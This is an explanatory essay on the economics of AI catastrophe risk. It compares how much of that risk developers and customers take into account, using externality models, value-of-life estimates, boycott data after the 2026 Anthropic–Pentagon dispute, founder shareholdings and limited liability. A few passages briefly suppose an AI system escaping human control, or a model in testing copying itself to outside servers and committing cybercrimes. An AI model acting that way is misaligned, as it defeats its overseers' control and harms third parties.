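# How much catastrophe risk AI developers take into account, compared with their customers

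## What it means to take a catastrophe risk into account

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and a great many people, firms and governments pay for or use them. Many researchers, and several of the people who run these companies, think such systems could cause a catastrophe. Someone might use a model to design a virus worse than smallpox, or an AI system might escape human control. The result could be human extinction or a very large harm that humanity survives. Most of the victims would have neither built the system nor bought it.

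A developer (the company, and also the founders and executives who decide for it) can take precautions such as testing a model for longer, holding it back, or making it refuse more requests, but each of these sacrifices money, speed or product quality. People in the field call that sacrifice the safety cost, or the alignment tax. A customer has almost no selfish reason to accept it. Developers have more at stake, since a catastrophe could take their shares and reputations as well as their lives, and some of them have said publicly that they fear extinction. How much more they have at stake can largely be calculated.

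### Costs that land on someone else

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people other than the one whose decision caused it. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) describes these costs as effects on people outside a transaction that are not reflected in its price.

Vehicle weight is a well-measured example of a risk that buyers impose on others. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, studied crashes between pairs of recent vehicles in *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025). Among pickups already heavier than the average vehicle, an extra 500 pounds was associated with about one fewer death among their own drivers and seven more among the drivers of the cars they hit, per million vehicles registered for a year. An article in Access Magazine, which draws on Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer's *Pounds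 That Kill* (2014), put the total cost that vehicle weight imposes on others in the United States at $136 billion a year, or $586 per vehicle, and observed that buyers have "little or no incentive" to consider it.

Sellers sometimes provide third-party protection, which is safety that mainly benefits people other than the buyer. One would expect the market to supply very little of it, since customers have little reason to ask for it. But from 2009, carmakers redesigned the front ends of their SUVs and pickups to meet a car's crumple zone instead of riding up over its hood. It took a voluntary industry-wide commitment, which IIHS helped to broker, to bring this about. In 2011–16, people in cars were 90% more likely to die in a crash with an SUV of over 5,000 pounds than in a crash with another car. In 2017–22 they were 20% more likely, and IIHS attributes most of the improvement to the redesign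 and to stronger cars with side airbags.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applied the same reasoning to AI. It pointed out that a major AI disaster could harm a large part of society beyond the company and its consumers, and predicted that companies would under-invest in preventing harm to future generations, who cannot penalize them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, classify the problem as a market failure, because companies may have too little reason to spend on reducing harm that falls on third parties. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists catastrophic risk among AI's externalities, alongside carbon emissions and electronic waste.

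Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates AI accidents that hurt customers from those that hurt third parties. If a firm buys an AI coding agent that brings down the firm's own systems, the firm has good reason to look for a better one, so demand gives developers some of the incentive that a safety rule would. But if a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits a string of cybercrimes, the victims may not be any developer's customers. Trout, who works for a company in the AI insurance business, finds that market discipline is weakest for large accidents of this second kind.

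### Where catastrophe differs from a car crash

The usual remedy for an externality of this sort is a lawsuit. A driver or a factory that injures people has to compensate them, so the cost comes back to whoever caused it. The remedy works only while the injurer can pay. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full, and such a party has less reason to take care than the law assumes. By Trout's estimate the most that any company can insure commercially is about $20 billion. A bill of that size would not break Alphabet or Microsoft, with net assets in the hundreds of billions. But the law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, asks what would happen if an AI system killed a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy, and from that point on, further deaths would make no difference to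 the company's finances. (Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose what they invested and no more, protects the owners from the remainder.)

The remedy fails if humanity goes extinct. Weil notes that nobody would be left to sue, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that nobody would be alive to pay damages.

Weil proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system does modest harm that could easily have been much worse, courts would add punitive damages for the risk the developer ran. The largest harm these damages can cover is the insurable maximum multiplied by the number of such near misses per catastrophe. With Trout's $20 billion as the maximum, covering a $10 trillion catastrophe would require about 500 near misses, which is a lot to count on.

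Extinction is also unusual because it would kill the people who helped cause it, whereas buying a heavy pickup makes the buyer safer while endangering others. Everyone therefore has some selfish reason to prevent extinction, and the question is how strong that reason is when weighed against the cost of safety.

### The decision rule

Five quantities are enough to describe the choice.

- *L* is the total harm, in money, if the catastrophe happens.
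- *q*, the influence on the risk, is how far one decider's choice changes the probability of catastrophe.
- *s*, the internalized share, is the part of the total harm that the decider suffers personally or financially, as a fraction of the whole.
- *a*, the weight on others, is how much the decider cares about harm to other people, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as about their own).
- *c* is the safety cost of the precaution.

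If the catastrophe happens, the decider suffers *sL*. Other people suffer the rest, (1 − *s*)*L*, and the decider counts that at the weight *a*. The precaution makes all of this less likely by *q*. So the decider accepts the precaution if

*q* × *L* × [*s* + *a*(1 − *s*)] ≥ *c*

Society as a whole suffers the entire harm, so its test is simply

*q* × *L* ≥ *c*

The expression in square brackets is the fraction of the harm that the decider counts. It equals 1, and the two tests agree, only if the decider would suffer all the harm or gives harm to others the same weight as harm to itself. If it is below 1, some precautions that pass society's test fail the decider's.

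The same rule applies to the pickup, where the precaution is leaving off the extra 500 pounds. Per million vehicle-years, this adds one death among the pickup's drivers and prevents seven among other people, so *s* is 0 and the condition becomes 7*a* ≥ 1. On safety grounds alone, buyers who care about a stranger at least one-seventh as much as about themselves should leave the weight off.

For AI developers, it matters that the internalized share covers more than legal damages. Trout asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against a major accident. He suspects that they would not, because they already stand to lose future profits and everything else they value, while the standard account of judgment-proof firms counts only present assets.

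### Putting the harm in money

A harm and the cost of preventing it must be in the same unit to be compared. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the value of about $10 million per life that American agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure reflects what people will give up for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to escape a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At the same rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head (about $85,000).

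Jones first gets a rough lower bound on the best amount to spend on mitigation by multiplying three numbers. A life is worth about 180 years of average consumption, the risk is 1%, and he supposes that spending 1% more on mitigation lowers that risk by at least 0.01% of its current level. The product is 1.8% of national income per year. His full model gives 15.8% a year for ten years in the baseline case, and an average of 8.1% over ten million runs with varied assumptions. In a third of those runs the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or because money did little to reduce it. The result depends heavily on how effective safety spending is, which nobody knows well.

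The willingness to pay in Jones's baseline is selfish in that it puts no value on future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on catastrophe prevention without counting people not yet born. But in Jones's model a single representative person decides for everyone, so everybody pays together and the risk depends on total spending. Someone who spent $100,000 alone would get almost none of the reduction, so people can be willing to pay as a group without that willingness ever showing up as individual demand.

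At $10 million each, the 8 billion lives lost in an extinction come to $80 quadrillion, or several hundred years of world output. No one could pay such a sum, and reading it as a price would be a mistake. It applies an American figure to a world in which most people are poorer and could pay far less for safety, while the very rich would pay more. It also takes a value inferred from people's choices about small risks and applies it to certain death. It leaves out future people, and in Jones's baseline, adding one future generation the size of the present population nearly doubles the best level of spending, to 29.5%. Jones tries values from $5 million to $15 million per life, which would put the total between $40 quadrillion and $120 quadrillion.

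Even if *L* is ten times too high, it can still be used to compare the customer with the developer, because both calculations use the same value. The error matters more when judging whether either would accept a particular safety cost.

A survivable catastrophe needs a separate benchmark from extinction, and $10 trillion is a convenient one. It is the cost of Weil's million deaths at $10 million per life, excluding damage to property or trade. The rule works differently for survivable catastrophes and extinction. After a survivable catastrophe, courts, share prices and reputations still exist, so decision-makers can differ a good deal in how much of the harm they bear. In an extinction, money stops mattering and each person loses one life.

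By society's test, a precaution that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million is worth up to $80 billion. To a decider who counts only their own life, one of 8 billion, it is worth $10. If that person gives others a weight of one-thousandth, it is worth about $80 million. For the survivable catastrophe, the same cut in probability is worth $10 million to society and $20,000 to a company that would lose $20 billion and counts only that loss. When the internalized share is this small, a precaution's value to the decider depends almost entirely on the weight they give others, which is by far the hardest of the five quantities to observe.

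### Exposure and influence

How much a person would lose in a catastrophe is separate from how much they can do to reduce the risk. A customer and a chief executive would each lose one life to extinction, valued here at $10 million, but the chief executive has far more influence over whether it happens. Suppose a chief executive's decision to delay a release lowers the probability of extinction by one percentage point. The delay is worth $100,000 to a purely selfish executive, the same as Jones's figure, and $800 trillion to society. A customer who switches to a safer product is one buyer among millions and changes the probability by a minute fraction of a percentage point.

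People who are exposed to a risk but can't influence it have no reason to act on it. A shareholder with a fortune in a developer's stock but no say in its decisions has a large *s* and a *q* close to zero. An engineer who could fix a dangerous flaw may have a large *q* and a small *s*.

Influence also differs from the size of the danger. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. For someone who believes the 10% figure, a precaution at one company that would remove a hundredth of the danger has a *q* of 0.1%, not 10%. Its *q* may be far lower if a rival is about to release a similar model without the precaution.

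Comparing developers with their customers therefore means asking both who takes more of the harm into account and whether that changes what gets built. Developers could take far more of it into account than their customers do and still build much the same systems at much the same speed. A chief executive who would accept a year's delay if no one else were building similar systems may see little point in it when a competitor is one month behind, because the delay would then reduce the risk less and hurt the company more.

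## Why one customer has almost no reason to pay for lower catastrophe risk

Suppose two AI products do the same job, but one comes from a more careful developer. Suppose also that if one billion customers all switched to the safer product, the probability of human extinction would fall by one percentage point. A billion is about the right number of customers, since OpenAI's ChatGPT alone had more than a billion monthly users in June 2026, according to *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026). The one-point reduction is a guess, and probably too high.

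If every customer contributes equally, one customer's move lowers the probability by one in 100 billion (10⁻¹¹). At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $0.0001, or a hundredth of a cent, to the customer who moves. It is worth about $800,000 to the world, because 8 billion people each get the same reduction.

If the billion customers could bind themselves to switch together, each would get the full percentage-point reduction in risk, worth $100,000 per person and $100 trillion to the whole group. Customers therefore have plenty to lose, but their demand for safety is weak because each decides separately. A customer who switches bears the whole cost and receives one 8-billionth of the benefit, while other people's switching protects them just as much if they stay put.

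A real developer would probably ignore the first several million lost customers and then change course, rather than adjust slightly for each one. One customer's departure would then almost certainly have no effect, with a very small chance of triggering the change. If nobody knows how many departures it would take, the average effect of one departure can be about as large as if the developer adjusted slightly each time.

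Almost any inconvenience outweighs a hundredth of a cent. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a Stanford working paper, used online choice experiments to estimate how much American adults would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the median was $11.40 and the mean $124.50. If the safer product were 1% less useful to the median person, perhaps because it refused a few more requests, that person would lose about 11 cents of value every month. Each month's loss would be over a thousand times what the lower risk of extinction is worth to them.

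### Buyers who are not small

If customers act together and count the lives of everyone in their group, the total benefit grows with the square of the group's size. A group of *n* people cuts the risk by *n* × 10⁻¹¹, and all *n* benefit, so the total benefit is *n*² × $0.0001. Ten thousand people acting together would each gain $1. The group would need about 2.4 million people for each member's gain to equal the price of a year's subscription at $20 a month.

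Some buyers are in effect groups of this kind.

| Who decides | Cut in the probability of extinction | Worth to the decider | Worth to the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer | 1 in 100 billion | $0.0001 | $800,000 |
| A company with 100,000 employees | 1 in 1 million | $1 million | $80 billion |
| The US government, with the influence of 1 million customers | 1 in 100,000 | $34 billion | $800 billion |
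| All 1 billion customers | 1 in 100 | $100 trillion | $800 trillion |

The company's $1 million would cover about 4% of a year's subscriptions for its staff, but that figure includes the value of every employee's life, and companies don't normally buy software to protect their employees from extinction. The same cut in risk is worth $10 to the executive who signs the contract. A survivable catastrophe might matter more to the company, since it would still exist to bear the loss. If it stood to bear $10 billion of a $10 trillion harm, the same cut in probability would be worth $10,000 to it.

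A government is the exception. The US government acts for about 340 million people and buys on a large scale. A $200 million contract, the size of one the Pentagon signed with a developer in 2025, brings in as much revenue as about 830,000 people paying $20 a month for a year. If the government has the influence of a million customers and counts its residents' lives, it should be willing to pay up to $34 billion for the safer product. Officials may not reason this way, since they also want the most capable systems for their own purposes.

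An insurer mostly sells to AI companies and their customers, but it can affect what they buy by making a precaution a condition of cover. Suppose its policyholders include 10 million of the billion customers, and getting them all to take the precaution lowers the probability of the $10 trillion catastrophe by one in 10,000. If the insurer has $20 billion at stake, which is Trout's estimate of the most a company can insure, it saves $2 million on average, while the world saves $1 billion. The insurer has no reason to care about losses above the policy limit. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned in the prospectus for its share sale that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

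Some buyers also own part of a developer. A company with $10 billion in a developer's shares could lose that investment after a survivable catastrophe, which roughly doubles the stake of the large company above. But the shares also gain value when the developer sells more and releases sooner, so it isn't obvious whether owning them makes the buyer want more caution or less.

### What customers do pay for

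Customers will pay for safety when they are the ones it protects. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) describes an experiment in which people could bid for a label guaranteeing that an AI service would not leak their data. The average bid was close to the theoretical optimum, and people who used AI personalization bid more than the label was worth. The guarantee probably helped raise the bids. The paper notes that a real label might not remove all doubt, and no developer could offer a guarantee against human extinction.

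Companies also want to limit their own legal exposure. According to Nolan, Anthropic mentions in its prospectus that customers might demand extra contractual protections. A developer's promise to cover a buyer's legal costs helps the buyer, but doesn't by itself make anyone else safer.

Some precautions protect both the buyer and everyone else. A model that reliably follows instructions is less likely to wreck the buyer's systems, and probably less likely to do something terrible outside them. But hardly any buyer gains from a model's refusal to help design a virus, and a biologist with a legitimate question may find it annoying. Buyers also notice reliability in daily use, whereas two products could feel identical even if one posed a much greater risk of extinction.

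Customers can leave a developer they dislike. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) describes a study in which Mark Egan of Harvard Business School and three colleagues examined card payments by 174 million American consumers. In April 2026, 2.9% of these consumers paid for a major AI service. The four developers in the study kept only 20% to 45% of their subscribers over a year, and switching jumped around major model releases. Subscribers treat the services as close substitutes and move when something better comes out. If many of them wanted lower catastrophe risk, little would stop them from switching for that reason too.

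Customers also notice prices. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 paying ChatGPT users how they would react if their plan cost 25% more. Of these, 43.5% said they would keep it, 20.3% would switch to a competitor, and the rest would downgrade or stop using AI tools. The sample is small and the question hypothetical. Still, the increase on a $20 subscription is only $5 a month, so a developer would have reason to worry about charging extra for a benefit its customers couldn't see.

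### Conscience instead of self-interest

People also consider others when they buy, and the decision rule accounts for this through the weight on others. The weight needed here is small. One customer's move is worth $800,000 to other people, so someone who cares about strangers one-millionth as much as about themselves should be willing to pay 80 cents for it. At a weight of one-thousandth, they should be willing to pay $800, which is more than three years of subscription fees. A little concern for strangers could therefore lead customers to pay for a safer product when self-interest wouldn't, if they knew which product was safer and believed that their choice mattered.

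The market itself may give them grounds to doubt the second of these. Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi (2024), in *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers*, analyzed people who dislike the harm their purchases do to others and will change what they buy because of it. When one such person gives up a unit of a polluting good, its price falls very slightly. Suppliers then make a little less, but other people buy a little more. Total output falls by only

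*S* / (*S* + *D*)

of a unit, where *S* is how much suppliers cut production when the price drops by a dollar, and *D* is how much more other people buy. If *S* is 60 and *D* is 40, giving up one unit lowers the total by 0.6.

This effect persists even in a large market, where nobody can move the price noticeably. With a million times as many buyers and suppliers, one person moves the price by a millionth as much, but a million times as many people respond.

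A buyer who values avoiding each unit of harm at *k* and ignores the effect on other buyers would act as if the good cost *k* more than its price. A buyer who understands the market adds only *k* × *S*/(*S* + *D*) to the price, and so buys more. As a result, people consume too much of the harmful good even if every consumer gives harm to others its full social weight. They would choose the right amount if they made the good at home, where cutting back would not lower the price for anyone else.

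When buyers choose between two products, their concern about harm may have no effect on what they buy. Kaufmann and colleagues consider a clean and a dirty product that work equally well, such as green and brown electricity, and suppose that everyone buys one unit. There is always an equilibrium in which the two cost the same and responsible buyers behave as if they were selfish. If everyone else buys whichever is cheaper and you switch to the clean product, its price rises slightly and somebody else switches to the dirty one. Total pollution stays the same, so you have no reason to pay extra either. This is the only equilibrium if the products differ little in the harm they do, or if clean producers cannot easily expand. If the products differ enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some people pay a premium for the clean one.

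In the selfish equilibrium, makers of the clean product earn no premium, so customers give them no reason to develop something cleaner. An outsider who sees that the clean product sells no better might wrongly conclude that nobody cares. People who overlook how their purchases affect other buyers can also make things worse. For example, someone who buys a lot of used clothing because it seems harmless may leave less for others, who then buy new.

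It is unclear how much of this carries over to AI. AI products are close substitutes, and if computing power is scarce, lower prices or looser usage limits can let other customers use the capacity that departing customers free up. But the economic model assumes many small suppliers, while only a few developers train the most capable AI systems. Kaufmann and colleagues think the logic will probably differ when a firm has market power, and might reverse when purchases influence what the firm does later. For AI, that influence may be the main way a customer matters, because revenue helps pay for the next AI model. A partial offset also makes very little difference to the calculation. With the example's 0.6, $800,000 becomes $480,000, and a weight of one-millionth still justifies paying 48 cents. The amount falls to zero only if the offset is complete, as in the two-product case.

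People's beliefs about their influence may matter more than the price mechanism. In October 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues surveyed 2,000 American consumers, asking each about one of eight choices, such as using less fuel or switching to green electricity. On average, 54% thought that a change in their own consumption would change the world total by the same amount, and 38% expected a smaller effect, with most of these expecting none. Respondents gave reasons for a smaller effect in a quarter of all written explanations, and in nearly two-thirds of those they said that one person was too small to matter.

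The survey also asked what people would pay to reduce their own contribution to a harm, first if the reduction lowered the world total and then if it did not. In the first case, 86% would pay something. The median for a ton of carbon dioxide was $50. But half of respondents would pay only if the reduction lowered the world total, and just 19% valued an ineffective reduction as much as an effective one. In laboratory experiments that the paper cites, people likewise chose less morally if someone else would have brought about the same outcome anyway.

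Nobody in the survey had to pay anything, and none of the questions concerned AI. Even so, it suggests why people who care enough about others to justify paying for lower risk in theory might not do so in practice. Someone who learns that their subscription changes the odds of extinction by one in 100 billion will probably treat that as zero, and many people would then pay nothing for it. To reach the $800,000, they would have to multiply that tiny probability by 8 billion lives, and few people do that when deciding what to buy.

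### The Pentagon drops Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gives some idea of how buyers react when a developer insists on protecting third parties. Anthropic had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Neither restriction has much to do with human extinction, but both mainly benefit people other than the buyer.

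Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the chronology from a court opinion. In January 2026, Secretary of War (formerly Defense) Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26. President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and on March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk. On March 6 the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. Defense contractors also may not use Claude for Pentagon work.

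Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. In August a federal judge in California found one of them to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block uses that the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the court would probably grant it.

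So the kind of buyer with the most reason to pay for third-party protection treated two such protections as a defect and dropped the supplier. But the department could evidently accept some limits. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal with similar red lines hours after Anthropic lost its contract. The California ruling also suggests that anger at Anthropic's public criticism played a part. Still, other developers could see that insisting on a restriction might lose them far more than one contract. Anthropic told its investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or not buy at all.

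Consumers moved the other way. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, used data from the app analytics firm Sensor Tower to show that American users uninstalled ChatGPT on Saturday, February 28, at nearly four times the previous day's rate. Downloads of Claude in the United States rose by 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, and on March 2 they overtook ChatGPT's for the first time. Yet ChatGPT's daily users in the United States were only 2% below the level of a week earlier. Its mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's, so Claude could grow a lot by taking a small share of ChatGPT's users.

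Some of the gain lasted at least through the following month. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a series of data briefs, reported that Claude's share of daily users among the seven leading chatbot apps rose from about 4% in February to 10% in March. TechRadar (2026) reported that Claude's share of chatbot referrals to websites more than doubled in March, to 2.91%, then fell to 2.66% in April. ChatGPT was losing share well before the dispute. By Apptopia's count, its share of daily users in the United States fell from 57% to 42% between August 2025 and February 2026, and Google's Gemini, which was not involved in the dispute, gained the most.

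Most paying ChatGPT customers were still subscribed after the boycott. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* tracked Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. By the end of June, 72.5% of those who had also been paying for Claude were still subscribed to ChatGPT, compared with 80.4% of those who had not. The true figures may be lower because the data come from emailed receipts, which can miss cancellations.

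*Pathways to AGI* (2026) interprets the surge as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its commercial interests may fit together better than critics had assumed. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* estimates that about 1% of ChatGPT's users joined the boycott and calls it a "rounding error" in OpenAI's business. Both can be right, because a loss of users that is negligible for OpenAI can be a large gain for a smaller company. So a developer with few consumers might profit from taking a public stand even though no single customer has a selfish reason to reward it.

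But these people could install a comparable app in a minute, and they knew from the news which company had refused the Pentagon and which had made a deal. Extra months of testing before a release rarely make the news, and customers may have to wait longer or pay more for a better model as a result. The boycott gives little reason to think that many customers would do either for the sake of more testing.

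## What developers stand to lose in money

The founders of an AI developer have far more money at stake than almost any of its customers. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its filings show how much of the company each of its seven co-founders owns. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts each holding at between 237 million and 241 million shares after the sale. Each holding was worth roughly $20 billion at the November 20 price of about $85 a share.

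A large holding, even one worth $20 billion, has less effect on how much an owner wants the company to spend on safety than its size suggests. The whole company is also worth much less than the harm a catastrophe could do.

### Who owns how much

The value of these holdings changes quickly. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* that hedge funds paid $111.50 a share when trading opened on November 19, and that the price closed at $88.91 the next day. The drop reduced the value of each founder's stake by about $5.4 billion.

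A founder's percentage stake in Anthropic and the company's reported value both depend on which shares are counted, as Singh explains in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*. In a November 10 filing, Anthropic expected to have about 13.1 billion shares outstanding after its IPO. A fully diluted count adds options, stock awards and other securities that could become shares later. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reported a value of $1.5 trillion at the offering price. That implies about 18 billion shares, so the valuation must be fully diluted.

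A founder with 239 million shares therefore owns about 1.8% of the outstanding shares, or 1.3% of the fully diluted total. Lichtenberg (2026) got 1.4% in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* by using an earlier fully diluted count of 16.9 billion. The fully diluted figures are better for thinking about catastrophe, because employees would also lose their options and unvested stock.

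Leaders of other developers own very different fractions of their companies. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg owned roughly 13% of Meta, and Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, owned roughly 3% each. Elon Musk is the largest shareholder in SpaceX, which owns xAI.

Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. The company filed for an initial public offering in June 2026, but the filing was confidential, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), so it doesn't show the public what he owns now. He has many investments outside OpenAI, and Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected the filing to bring closer scrutiny of possible conflicts of interest between them and his job. A chief executive who owns no shares in a developer can still gain or lose with it, for example by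 owning part of a supplier.

### Why the percentage cancels

Zuckerberg owns ten times as large a fraction of Meta as an Anthropic founder owns of Anthropic. But shareholders pay for a precaution in the same proportion as they bear a loss, so his larger stake doesn't give him a financial reason to want ten times as much spent on safety.

Let *V* be the value of the company, *C* what the company gives up for the precaution, and *f* the fraction that one owner holds. If the catastrophe would destroy the company, the owner stands to lose *fV*. The precaution makes this less likely by *q*, the influence on the risk, and costs the owner *fC*. So a purely financial owner accepts it if

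*f* × *q* × *V* ≥ *f* × *C*

The fraction *f* is on both sides and drops out, which leaves

*q* × *V* ≥ *C*

If a precaution at a company worth $1.5 trillion lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it's worth up to $1.5 billion of the company's money. A founder who owns 1.3% of the company gains about $20 million on average from the lower risk, and loses about $20 million if the company spends the full $1.5 billion. For an owner with 13%, both amounts are $195 million, and for someone with a single $83 share, both are about 8 cents. All three would approve the precaution if it cost $1.4 billion and reject it if it cost $1.6 billion.

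The same precaution is worth $10 billion to society if the catastrophe is the survivable one, which does $10 trillion of harm, and $80 trillion if it is extinction. The company's value therefore determines what share of the harm its owners together internalize. For Anthropic, that share is 15% for the survivable catastrophe and about 0.002% for extinction.

Both figures are upper limits. A company might keep some of its value after causing a disaster, particularly if nobody could prove the connection. After extinction, no shareholders would be alive to bear the loss.

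Even so, 15% is far more than any ordinary customer takes into account. A large corporate buyer that stood to lose $10 billion in the same catastrophe would bear 0.1% of the harm, and its choice of supplier would hardly affect the risk.

Anthropic's internalized share has also grown quickly. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, or 0.6% of $10 trillion. By the time of the share sale, its owners had about 24 times as much to lose.

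This growth makes owners more willing to pay for precautions with a fixed price, such as a laboratory or a team of testers. It has little effect on their willingness to pay for precautions whose cost grows with the company's value. If a month's delay costs the owners 1% of that value, it has to lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point to be worth it. The required reduction is the same at $1.5 trillion as at $61.5 billion, because *V* is now on both sides and also cancels. Delay is probably one of the most expensive precautions a developer can take, so a higher valuation may not make anyone more willing to delay.

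### What a large holding does change

Owners with larger stakes have more reason to learn about a risk, because learning about it takes the same amount of time however much they own. Someone with $10,000 of Anthropic stock would gain $10 on average from the precaution above, too little to justify an evening spent reading about AI safety. A founder would gain $20 million, enough to justify months of study.

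Founders can often act on what they learn, too. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that has no claim on profits but gives the seven founders' joint company 50.1% of the shareholder votes on most matters.

Control of the company is valuable to founders because it lets them spend the company's money instead of their own. A founder with a 1.3% stake who paid for a precaution personally would bear the whole cost but receive 1.3% of the financial benefit. If the company pays, the other owners bear 98.7% of the cost.

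Some founders want safety for reasons other than money, such as conscience or fear for their own lives. If they control their companies, those with smaller stakes can spend more company money on safety at the same personal cost. A founder willing to give up $1 million for a safer model could approve about $77 million of company spending with a 1.3% stake, but only $7.7 million with a 13% stake.

The third difference is that founders aren't diversified. A founder may have almost everything in one company, whereas a pension fund can lose its Anthropic shares and carry on. Each Anthropic founder sold about 3.38 million shares in the offering, for $280 million. Suppose for simplicity that a founder has only this money and the remaining $20 billion in shares, and that each halving of wealth hurts as much as the last. Losing the shares would then halve the founder's wealth about six times. To avoid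 a 0.1% chance of that, the founder would give up as much as 0.43% of the shares, and so would want the company to spend up to $6.5 billion on the precaution, over four times as much as a diversified owner would.

The true multiple could easily be smaller. Someone left with $280 million is still extremely rich, and may not feel the last few halvings much. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so much of the loss might fall on charities. And a founder who is afraid of losing a fortune has a reason to hurry if the company might also collapse because a competitor releases a better model first.

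### How limited liability makes gambles attractive

Limited liability has its largest effect when a dangerous choice is also profitable, because owners keep the profit if things go well, while other people bear most of the harm if they don't.

Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion can skip some months of testing. There is a 99% chance that nothing goes wrong and the company gains $50 billion. There is a 1% chance that the model causes the $10 trillion catastrophe and the company is worth nothing afterwards. In billions of dollars, the owners' average result is

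99% × 50 − 1% × 1,500 = +34.5

and society's, counting the company's gain, is

99% × 50 − 1% × 10,000 = −50.5

The $85 billion difference between the two results is the average harm to victims that the owners never pay for. Owners would take this gamble for any gain above about $15 billion, but it is worthwhile for society only if the gain is at least $101 billion.

Owners of a less valuable company should take the same gamble for an even smaller gain. If a start-up is worth $1 billion, its owners can lose at most $1 billion, so a gain of just over $10 million should be enough. Owners of a developer that is about to go bankrupt have almost nothing to lose and might take the gamble for any gain.

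Industrial pollution provides some evidence that companies behave this way. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* on when a parent company has to pay to clean up its subsidiary's pollution. Regional courts had applied different standards, so the ruling gave some parent companies more protection and changed little for others. The finance researchers Pat Akey and Ian Appel compared the two groups' plants before and after the ruling. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at subsidiaries whose parents gained protection. Lower spending on pollution control seems to have been the cause, since production didn't rise to match.

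An increase of 5% to 9% is much smaller than one would expect if owners cared only about their liability. Other rules still applied to these plants, and most managers presumably don't want to poison their neighbors. Removing or adding liability for an AI catastrophe might change behavior less, because cleanup costs are fairly predictable and companies had paid them many times, while nobody has ever had to pay for an AI catastrophe.

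A technology company could deliberately use the same protection by putting its AI work into a subsidiary, to try to keep the rest of its assets out of reach of the subsidiary's victims.

### What the victims could collect

Lawmakers could respond by making developers liable for more of the harm, but they would face the judgment-proof problem. The economist Steven Shavell found in 1986 that this problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where a company that has taken reasonable care pays nothing.

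Suppose that a model carries a 1% risk of the survivable catastrophe and that the precaution removes a tenth of it. If the company is liable no matter how careful it was, the precaution saves its owners $1.5 billion on average. If the precaution counts as reasonable care and so frees them from liability altogether, it saves them 1% of $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion, which is more than the $10 billion it is worth to society. (This supposes that the owners lose money only through lawsuits.)

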